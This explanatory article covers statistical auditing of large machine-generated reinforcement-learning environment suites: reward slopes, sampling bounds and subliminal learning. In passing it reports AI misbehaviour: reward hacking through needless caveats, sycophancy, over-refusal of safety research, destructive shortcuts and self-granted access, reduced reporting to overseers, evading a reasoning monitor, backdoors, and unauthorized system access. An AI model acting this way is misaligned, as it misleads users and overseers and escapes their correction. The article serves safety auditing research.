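# Statistical auditing of large machine-generated reinforcement-learning environment suites

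## What is an environment suite, and what does a statistical audit of one ask?

A reinforcement-learning environment suite is a collection of tasks that a developer uses to train an AI model by trial and error. Each task, called an environment, has instructions, tools and a reward function, which is a rule or program that scores what the model does. Suites now contain thousands of environments, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and AI models write many of them. A statistical audit estimates what a suite rewards as a whole, usually by examining some of its environments, and reports how far off the estimate could be.

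Developers already check individual environments for faults. An audit examines the whole suite because thousands of environments could together push a model toward an unwanted habit, even if none of them has a visible fault.

### Reinforcement learning in one coding environment

An environment might, for example, be built from a bug that makes a small calendar program crash whenever a user enters February 29. The instructions are the bug report and a request to fix the bug. The tools are a command line and a file editor, which work on an isolated copy of the program's code. The reward function is a script that runs tests on the edited code and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

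One attempt at the task is called an episode. The model reads the report, opens some files, changes a few lines, perhaps runs the program, and declares the work finished. The script then runs, and the episode ends with a reward. The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule for choosing actions. Given everything in the episode so far, it assigns a probability to each thing it could write next. The choice is partly random, so eight episodes in the same environment will usually differ.

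Training turns those differences into changes in the policy. In GRPO, a common training method that *LegoEnv* (2026) applied to 1,516 environments, the policy makes a group of attempts at one environment and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose three of eight attempts fix the crash. The average reward is 0.375, so each successful episode is 0.625 above it and each failed one is 0.375 below. (The standard version also divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group.) The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the successful episodes slightly more probable and the text of the failed ones slightly less. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing. For this reason, *LegoEnv* mostly selected environments that a teacher model had solved in one to six of eight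 attempts.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular methods for updating the model give the same credit to every token, or word fragment, in an episode. The algorithm has no information about which of the model's edits fixed the crash. If the three successful episodes happened to contain long warnings in the code comments, the update makes long warnings more probable too. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many environments. But if attempts with warnings earn slightly more reward in environment after environment, the effects do not cancel out, and the trained policy can develop a general tendency, or trait, as a result.

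### How models write environments in bulk

Some pipelines start from existing human work. For *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 33.3 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from the code-hosting site GitHub and filtered them down to about a million. For each one, a model working as a building agent set up the program and wrote a test script. The pipeline accepted a script only if it failed on the code before the human fix and passed on the code after it. A further check rejected scripts that searched the source files for expected text without running anything. This produced 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 software projects.

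Other pipelines do without the human project. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) began with the names of 100 popular internet domains, which a model expanded into 1,000 scenarios such as an online shop or a travel service. For each scenario, the model wrote ten user tasks, then a database to support them, sample records to fill it, and tools for reading and changing the records. It then wrote code that compares the database before and after an episode. When code crashed, the pipeline sent the error message back to the model for another try, up to five times. During training, a separate judge model uses the comparison and the record of the episode to decide whether the policy completed the task.

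Wang and colleagues spent $57.09 per 100 samples with GPT-5 as the generator, or under $600 per thousand. Costs elsewhere are similar in scale. The four methods compared in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or fewer than 30,000 tokens per environment. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had coding agents write every line of five game and physics environments at what they call minimal compute cost, though five environments are far too few to make a suite.

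Published sizes vary enormously, partly because people count different things. *Agent World Model* is usually described as 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks, and OpenEnv's *Environments*, a public catalogue, lists it that way. Yet each task has its own instructions and its own reward function, so for an auditor interested in rewards the collection holds 10,000 environments that share 1,000 databases. With that caution, the range looks like this:

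- Research suites often hold a few hundred environments or fewer. *EnvSched* (2026) mentions one of 85 and another of 191, while the catalogue also lists RLVE Gym, with 400.
- An agent built 1,827 environments for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), whose training also drew on 50,275 search tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a separate project, Agent-World, with nearly 2,000 environments.
- The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives 30,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tasks. In the general group both the prompts and the environments are synthetic.

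Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, but it doesn't give a total.

The number of environments can greatly exceed the number of ideas behind them. The thousand scenarios in *Agent World Model* derive from 100 names. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) turns families of solved mechanisms into different stories. A routing problem becomes education logistics, and a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a limit) becomes the planning of an adaptive-sports program. An oddity in how one family scores answers could recur in every story based on it.

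### An example suite

Suppose a developer asks a single model for 10,000 environments. The model drafts 50 templates and fills in each one 200 times with different names, files and data. Some templates produce coding tasks like the calendar bug. Others produce writing tasks, such as replying to a customer or summarizing a report. A grading model scores the writing against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should cover. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Reviewers have looked at the environments and found them acceptable.

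The developer wants the trained model to add a caveat when there is real doubt, and only then. In some templates, however, the rubric gives a little credit for "acknowledging limitations" whether or not the answer has any worth mentioning. A reviewer who saw one such rubric would probably approve it, since this is a reasonable thing to ask of a summary. But if a great many environments share it, the model could learn to add caveats where there is no real doubt.

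The suite is invented, but a similar trait has appeared in real training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. Among other things, the model kept adding disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

### Soundness and the average

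A reviewer can judge whether an environment is sound by examining that environment alone. The reviewer checks whether the instructions are clear, whether the task is possible, and whether correct solutions earn the reward and incorrect ones do not. A fault visible at this level, such as a test that accepts a wrong answer, is a defect.

Auditors cannot tell from any single environment what the suite rewards on average. They also need a standard to compare that average with, either what the developer intended or what some other suite would have rewarded. The aggregate skew is the difference between the suite's average and that standard for a given behavior.

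*LegoEnv* clearly shows that the two questions can have different answers. Its environments passed a sensible check that replaying the reference solution earns the reward and doing nothing does not. But every request in the collection requires at least one change to a database, so no environment rewards declining a request. After supervised training (imitation of worked examples) on this material, two of the weaker starting models lost five to eight points on a benchmark category that tests whether a model holds back when none of its tools fits the request. The soundness check may have helped create this gap, because an environment where the right response is to do nothing would fail it.

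In a less certain case, Zarov and colleagues trained groups of cooperating agents on 147 environments. The agents kept refusing almost all harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they reported problems to human overseers less often as training continued. The researchers suspect this happened because reporting was never rewarded, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

### Sampling and its errors

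Most teams cannot read 10,000 environments closely, so an auditor reads some of them and draws conclusions about the rest. The population is the whole set the auditor wants to make a claim about. A random sample is a subset chosen by chance, with every environment equally likely to be selected. The first 100 files in the folder would be a poor substitute because they might all come from one template.

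If an auditor draws 100 environments from the example suite and finds 30 whose rubrics reward caveats whether or not they are needed, the best estimate for the whole suite is 30%. A different draw might have given 26 or 35. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling variation, and here it is about 4.6 percentage points. A sample of 400 would roughly halve it. The size of the suite hardly affects precision, so 100 environments drawn from 800,000 give almost as precise an estimate as 100 drawn from 10,000. The standard error covers only sampling variation, so it understates the total error if the auditor misreads rubrics.

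The auditor also needs a rule for when to object. Suppose the developer can accept such rubrics in 20% of the environments, and the auditor decides to object on finding 28 or more in a sample of 100. If the true share is 20%, chance alone will produce a false alarm in about 3 audits out of 100. If the true share is 30%, the auditor will object in about 70 audits out of 100 and miss the problem in the other 30, so the audit's power against a 30% share is about 70%. A stricter rule would reduce both false alarms and power. Power is always defined for a skew of a stated size, and if an audit had little power to detect a skew of that size, finding nothing is weak evidence that the skew is absent.

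### The suite in hand and the generator

An auditor who read all 10,000 environments in the suite without error would know exactly how many of them reward needless caveats. The auditor still would not know what the generator, the model that wrote them, would produce if the developer requested another 10,000.

When an audit makes a claim about the generator, the suite is a sample of the generator's output, and its effective size is closer to the number of templates than the number of environments. Suppose 10 of the 50 templates contain the rubric. If the generator produces each template independently, another set of 50 could easily include 6 or 14 with the rubric. The 200 environments written from one template add almost no information about the generator, because either all of them contain the rubric or none do. This uncertainty matters to a developer deciding whether to keep using the generator,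 but not to one deciding whether to train on this suite.

Some systems have no finished suite to audit. *SPADE* (2026) trains the environment-writing model alongside the agent, so the mix of environments shifts as the agent improves, and an audit done at one point in training may not hold later. Even when the list of environments is fixed, training may use some far more often than others, as the automated curricula in *Avalon-M1* do. An average over the list then differs from an average over the training episodes, and the average over episodes is the one that bears on the policy's traits.

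### What developers have published

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published an audit of a whole suite for aggregate skew. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) comes closest. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward signal, designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

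That search measured what a reward favors across many tasks, in a case where any single goblin was harmless. But OpenAI ran it only after people had noticed the habit, and it covered one kind of behavior. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much extra reward a goblin earned. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a related OpenAI project, describes how to turn a learned reward model into a readable rubric. It examines the scorer rather than a collection of environments.

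Most of what Anthropic has published concerns soundness. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview also describes unbalanced training data, in which each item may look benign but contributes to a harmful result "in aggregate". The document lists this among the sources of misalignment that developers cannot detect in the data. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because an auditor who knows what to count can measure an imbalance in the data. The same document reports a case in which staff noticed that the model was refusing too many requests about AI safety research, then traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets.

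Anthropic has also had an early version of Mythos Preview score every environment from 0 to 100 on whether it could encourage power-seeking or very broad goals. An earlier model did much the same for Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Scoring failed for 0.3% of the environments, which people checked by hand, and none of the rest scored above 18. Staff reviewed everything above 5 and found nothing concerning. The published results include the maximum score but no average and no comparison with another suite. Because only scores above 5 prompted a review, this screen would not have flagged a suite in which every environment scored 4.

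## How can environments that each look sound add up to a skewed suite?

A suite in which every environment scored 4 on Anthropic's power-seeking screen could do harm, depending on how small tendencies add up during training. Auditors can work this out from one number for each environment and one for the suite.

### Reward slope and aggregate skew

The reward slope is the extra reward that one environment gives for showing a certain behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1. For environment i,

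bᵢ = (average reward with the behavior) − (average reward without it),

where the episodes are otherwise alike. If summaries with a needless caveat earn 0.83 on average and the same summaries without it earn 0.80, the slope is 0.03. A negative slope means that the environment penalizes the behavior. Each environment has a separate slope for every behavior an auditor might ask about, such as adding caveats or refusing.

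The aggregate skew of a suite of n environments is

skew = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n − b*,

where b* is the average slope that the developer intended or that a comparison suite has. If training uses some environments more often than others, the auditor should weight each slope by its environment's share of the episodes.

Suppose the slopes for needless caveats in the 10,000-environment example suite average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the developer intended an average of zero. If the slopes follow a bell curve, 54% of the environments reward the caveat and 46% penalize it. Because the slopes vary far more than their average differs from zero, an auditor can learn very little from a single environment about whether the suite is skewed. For example, environments with a slope of 0.10 are only about 10% more common in this suite than in one whose slopes average zero.

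The average slope is much more informative. If the 10,000 slopes were independent and differed from zero only by chance, the standard error of their average would be 0.10 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.001. The actual average of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

That calculation assumes the slopes are independent. If each of the 50 templates gave all 200 of its environments the same slope, there would be only 50 independent slopes, and the standard error would be about 0.014. An average of 0.01 would then be weak evidence about the generator, but the policy would still be training on a suite that adds an average of 0.01 to the reward for a needless caveat.

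### Why a policy can learn what a reader misses

A reviewer who reads environments one at a time judges each separately, but training combines their effects. Suppose each environment's slope acts as a small push on the policy's tendency to add caveats, with a mean of 0.01 in arbitrary units and a standard deviation of 0.10. The consistent part of the total push grows in proportion to the number of environments, while the random part grows only with its square root. Over 100 environments, the total is about 1 (100 × 0.01) and its random variation is also about 1 (0.10 × √100). Over 10,000, the total is about 100 and the random variation about 10.

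The training algorithm can also magnify small differences in reward, because standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight summaries are equally good, but the four with a caveat score 0.82 and the four without score 0.80. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the summaries with a caveat get +1 and the others get −1. They would get the same values if the scores were 0.90 and 0.10. If some attempts in a group fail the task outright, their low scores account for most of the spread, and the caveat has little effect.

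Kim and Choi (2026) report a result consistent with this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. In two of their experimental settings, they replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only the ranking, and the policy acquired the trait they were studying about as strongly as before. The average slope is therefore a better guide to a trait's direction than to its eventual size.

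### Rare defects

An average slope of 0.01 can come from a small number of broken environments instead of a mild tilt across the whole suite. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 environments have a broken grader that gives 1 to any answer with a caveat and 0 to any answer without one, while the other 9,900 ignore caveats. The average slope is again 0.01, and the standard deviation is still almost exactly 0.10. An auditor who knew only those two figures could not tell this suite from the earlier one. The repair would be different, though, because the developer would only have to fix or delete the 100 broken environments.

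Each of these environments has a fault that a careful reader could find. They stay in the suite because nobody reads them or because the reader misses the fault. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), checks before Claude Mythos Preview was trained found and fixed many faulty environments but did not catch all of them in time.

Some defects are hard to see because they lie in code that many environments share. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, an error let the reward code read the model's reasoning, which Anthropic generally keeps out of training rewards. The error affected only office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments. A reviewer who read only the instructions and rubric for one of these environments would probably have found nothing wrong. Anthropic is uncertain how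 much the error changed the model's reasoning.

### Imbalance among harmless items

A suite can be skewed even when every environment scores its task correctly. Suppose 800 environments contain requests written in security jargon. In 600 of them the request is harmful, so refusing earns 1 and complying earns 0. In the other 200 the request is legitimate and the rewards are reversed. Across all 800, refusing earns an average of (600 − 200) / 800, or 0.5, more than complying.

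A policy that could always distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones would earn full reward without reacting to the jargon. When a policy can't reliably distinguish them, it does best by refusing, since three quarters of the training requests that use the jargon are harmful. It may then keep refusing in ordinary use, where most people who write that way could have good reasons.

Anthropic calls this kind of problem proxy misalignment, which it defines as accidental misgeneralization from biased or unbalanced data. It distinguishes this from direct misalignment, where the data rewards the bad behavior itself, and from emergent misalignment, where the data rewards one bad behavior and the model generalizes to others. In proxy misalignment, the data may contain no bad behavior. One of Anthropic's examples is the difficulty of calibrating refusals, which requires a diverse and balanced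 mix of cases for refusing and complying. Another, theoretical example is that a model rewarded only for harmless long-term planning might come to seek power because power is useful for most plans.

The same document describes excessive refusals of AI safety research requests, a case that closely resembles the jargon example. An imbalance between existing "agentic safety" datasets led to refusals of prompts with certain stylistic features. Staff showed that these features caused the refusals, then corrected the imbalance without adding any training data about AI safety research. Anthropic gives no refusal rates from before or after the correction and does not specify whether the datasets were for supervised or reinforcement learning.

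Anthropic expects proxy misalignment to be less severe than the kinds developers can see in the data, because it has no reason to think accidental generalizations will be strategic or consistent across contexts. Its experience with Mythos Preview suggests some caution, since during early internal use the model sometimes took destructive shortcuts or gave itself more access than it should have had. Anthropic attributes this mainly to accidental misgeneralization and believes gaps in the coverage of its environments were an important cause. It responded by adding reinforcement learning environments that penalize such actions.

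A change in the relative weight of several rewards can have the same effect as a change in the mix of environments. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together made the model sycophantic, though it did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of each.

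Imbalance can produce stranger results in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. Anthropic lists the inductive backdoors of Betley and colleagues (December 2025) as an example of proxy misalignment. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains some trigger, and here the model acquires it by generalizing from items that may each look benign. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a related result from Betley and colleagues' work, in which models fine-tuned on outdated bird names sometimes adopted a persona from the period of those names. Each name is unremarkable by itself, and the pattern is apparent only to someone who notices that they all come from the same period.

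Selection alone can create an imbalance. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) started with an existing set of preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse response to one prompt. They scored each pair by how much an instruction expressing some bias would raise a model's probability of the better response relative to the worse one, then kept the highest-scoring pairs. Models trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without generating new attempts, often took on the bias. Environment pipelines also discard most of their candidates, but it is not known whether ordinary filters for quality or difficulty can skew a suite in this way.

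### Signals that carry no meaning to a reader

An auditor could see each of the imbalances above by counting the right thing. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that looks unrelated to a reader, an effect they named subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the original design and repeat part of it. The experimenters give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes any response that contains something other than numbers in the right format. A student model, starting from the same base model as the teacher, learns to imitate the remaining responses. A control student does the same with numbers from a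 teacher that had no such instruction. Both students then answer questions such as what their favorite animal is. Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and they transmitted misaligned behavior as well as animal preferences.

In the reproduction, each student trained on 10,000 responses. When the teacher's trait was a liking for Donald Trump, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at distinguishing a biased teacher's numbers from the control's, where guessing would score 0.50.

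The effects are also erratic. Several animals became less popular with the student model after it trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred them, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transmission in eight new tasks, but in one of them, summarization, a preference for whales passed on at close to 100% while a preference for giraffes did not pass on at all.

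Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for a trait to transfer. They argued mathematically that if two models start with the same parameters, a training step that makes one imitate the other's outputs tends to move its parameters in the same direction as the other's, whatever the outputs are about. They also found no transfer in experiments with unrelated models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) supports this with a different trait, skill at counting letters. A Qwen student gained 32.5 percentage points from training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

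More sensitive tests show that a shared base model greatly helps subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students favored the target animal more than any control student did, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

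Tang and colleagues also found that simple number frequencies carry part of the signal. They generated random numbers that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number, and these still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A statistical comparison can therefore detect at least some of the signal that a reader cannot see.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on training details. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when it saw the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. They concluded that subliminal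 learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA.

Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and reached a different conclusion. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a fully trained student named cats 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on named them 87% of the time. Full training also transmitted the trait, but only with far more data. Adding new examples strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set did not. This matters for large suites, which could supply much more data than most of these experiments used. However, all the subliminal learning results above come from training a student on a teacher's outputs, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning trains on its own attempts.

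### Subliminal learning from rewards

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to reinforcement learning. A neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, a judge model with a favorite animal picked the best and the worst, and the student then trained on those choices. The student's preference shifted toward the judge's animal, even though the judge had written none of the sequences. But the student trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a fixed set of choices, not with reinforcement learning on fresh attempts.

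Kim and Choi ran that test using GRPO. Their policies, which had between one and two billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. A judge with a favorite animal scored each list by the probability the judge assigned to it. Each run was paired with another that started from the same parameters but used a judge with a different favorite. The difference between the paired runs shows the effect of the judge's preference.

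To a first approximation, one update changes the policy's preference by

ΔB ≈ η × (A₁k₁ + A₂k₂ + …),

with one term for each attempt. Here η is the learning rate, A is the attempt's score relative to its group, and k is the amount by which the attempt would become more probable if the policy moved toward the animal. A list of numbers can have a high k because of how the policy's parameters happen to be connected. If the judge tends to favor such lists, rewarding them strengthens the preference, although no animal ever appears in an episode. A reward slope for mentioning the animal would be undefined here, so an auditor who counted mentions would miss the effect entirely.

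The experiment covered 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two produced too many invalid lists to use, and 17 of the remaining 46 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty of these findings should be a false alarm. A typical effect changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and the policies' actual answers rarely changed. Transfer was not established in any combination where the judge came from a different model family. A judge that favored harsh answers made one policy describe itself as harsher, but this changed the choices implied by its scores by less than one percentage point.

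Subliminal learning can therefore happen in reinforcement learning, at least in a laboratory setting. The judges returned exact probabilities, which hold more information than a rubric grade, and no model wrote environments for the experiment. The result applies most directly to suites where a judge closely related to the policy assigns the rewards. It is weaker evidence about a generator whose environments score the policy with ordinary test scripts.

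### Would other training wash out a slight skew?

A slope of 0.01 may be too weak to matter when the policy receives much stronger training on other things. The average slope already accounts for environments in the suite that push the other way, but it doesn't account for the policy's other training data or the penalty that many algorithms add for moving away from the starting policy.

The same skew could have a negligible effect in one training run and an obvious one in another, depending on the size of the penalty. Suppose training maximizes reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. If the only choice is whether to add a caveat, the best policy shifts the log-odds of adding one by the slope divided by β. With a slope of 0.01 and β of 0.1, a policy that began by adding needless caveats 10% of the time would end at 10.9%. With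 β of 0.01, it would end at 23%.

Experiments give less reason to rely on such restraints when signals have no visible meaning. Kim and Choi found that a trait still transferred under a KL penalty, even though it accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect on the scores. Feng and colleagues found that stronger penalties often increased the transfer of hidden biases, perhaps because penalties favor simple solutions. Those experiments did not use reinforcement learning, however.

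Dilution with unrelated data may help more. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method for recovering a teacher's hidden instruction from its data. In tests that mixed that data with unrelated material, the method identified the instructed trait whenever the mixture still changed the student's behavior, which implies that some mixtures no longer changed it.

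Later training does not always remove a trait either. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Researchers had implanted the backdoors on purpose, so they may be more durable than an accidental skew.

OpenAI accidentally trained its models to mention goblins. The reward that favored these mentions applied only when the model used the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. OpenAI then found many examples that mentioned such creatures in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.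 Reusing a model's outputs as training data can thus reinforce a habit that other training might have weakened.

The sycophancy case best supports the objection. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, so one part of training was offsetting a tendency that another part encouraged. This protection lasted only until the April 2025 changes reduced that signal's influence.

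## What can people learn from reading a random sample?

An auditor can read a random sample to check whether a suite contains a certain fault or to estimate how common a feature is. Checking for a fault usually takes less reading, because a single example proves that it exists.

### The chance of meeting a fault

If a fraction p of a suite's environments have a fault, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting at least one faulty environment is

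1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a fault in 1% of environments, this comes to 63% with 100 draws and 95% with 300.

An auditor who finds no instance of a fault in n random draws can use the same formula to work out how common the fault could still be. Setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the fault's frequency is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

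After 100 random draws with no faults, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty environments is 3%, or 300 in a suite of 10,000. If the true share were 3% or more, fewer than 5% of random samples of 100 would contain no faulty environments. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the true share is below 3%.

Both formulas assume that readers recognize the fault when they see it. If a reader catches only half of the faulty items, 100 clean draws give a bound of 6% instead of 3%. A reader who doesn't know that something counts as a fault will never report it, however large the sample.

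### When reward code could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic has published estimates of how often it accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward signal, so this is a useful case for these formulas. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reasoning also affects the reward, training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it less reliable as evidence of the model's intentions.

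Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* covers three incidents involving the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning. With Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been confusion about whether avoiding exposure of the reasoning was a priority. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. The third incident is the error that affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's episodes. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic reports that in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are trained to score answers.

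Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function would probably have caught the 8% fault. The formula supports this. A random sample of 100 episodes has a 99.98% chance of including at least one exposed episode, and would include about eight on average. Even 36 episodes would give a 95% chance of including one. But readers would have to look at the reward function's input, not just the instructions and rubric. Redwood Research adds that somebody would have had to tell them that reasoning didn't belong in that input.

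The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 30,000. Reading that many at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

Anthropic later revised its estimates in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new figures in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming that readers draw episodes at random and recognize every exposure.

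| Model | Episodes exposed | Chance that 100 draws include one | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |

The two estimates for Mythos Preview may differ because the August one covers episodes used in training. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic considers the 2.7% a lower bound.

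The August figures weaken Redwood Research's claim that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours. If only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes were exposed, a simple random sample of 100 would most likely have included none of them. The claim about Mythos Preview holds under either estimate, as does the broader point that a small, regular audit would have taken little work. Redwood Research estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught such environments fairly reliably before training.

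By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially reduced how well people can monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning. He cites SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic had reported in April that the success rate in runs with long reasoning rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Ryan, a contributor to the Redwood Research article, suspects that other features of Anthropic's training did more than these accidents to make its models' reasoning less open.

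Anthropic also admits that it believed almost all sources of the leak were gone before it found more. A random sample helps because it is drawn from all episodes, including those affected by sources nobody has found. According to the report on Webull, new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1%. By the rule of three, about 3,000 random episodes with no exposure would support a rate below 0.1% at the 95% level. But if the true rate were 0.05%, which meets the target, a sample of 3,000 would still contain at least one exposed episode 78% of the time. To confirm the target in that case, an auditor would need a larger sample and a rule that allowed for a few exposures.

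A program can replace most of the reading when the fault is as specific as a reward that depends on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research suggests drawing random episodes, changing the reasoning and nothing else, and running the reward function again. If the reward changes by more than it does when the same episode is scored twice, the reasoning must be affecting it. A developer could run this test on 30,000 episodes far more easily than people could read them. The test could still miss a grader that receives the reasoning but happens to give the altered version the same score.

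### Episodes, environments and the list they come from

The 8% is a share of episodes, and the share of environments with the error could be different. If the affected environments ran four times as often as the average one, they would make up only 2% of the suite. A sample of 100 environments would then have an 87% chance of including an affected one, compared with 99.98% for a sample of 100 episodes.

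Episodes are usually a better unit than environments for judging what a policy learned, because a random draw of episodes from the training log is more likely to include the environments that training used most. There is no log before training. Redwood Research acknowledges that faults are therefore harder to catch before the first production model, since the developer may not yet have a representative sample.

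An auditor can draw environments at random from the list and weight each one by its planned share of training. Suppose 30 of 100 sampled environments reward needless caveats, but training will use each of those 30 half as often as each of the other 70. The estimated share of training that rewards needless caveats is then 15 / (15 + 70), or about 18%.

A large sample of episodes can also mislead if it comes from only a few environments, because a fault in an environment's code affects all of that environment's episodes. If a fault affects 8% of environments, an auditor who reads 1,000 episodes, 100 from each of 10 randomly chosen environments, has only a 57% chance of encountering it, the same as if they had read one episode from each. Reading one episode from each of 1,000 environments would make encountering it nearly certain.

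Survey statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of episodes, m is the number from each environment, and ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same environment. If ρ is 1, as it is for the code fault, the 1,000 episodes are worth 10. For something that varies from one attempt to the next, such as whether the policy adds a caveat, ρ might be 0.1, and the same 1,000 episodes would be worth about 92.

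A random sample cannot reveal anything about items missing from the list it was drawn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the problem, although the search it describes did not use random sampling. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It later discovered a fourth case in a set of transcripts that also had internet access but had been left out of the search, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case as serious.

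### Dividing the suite before sampling

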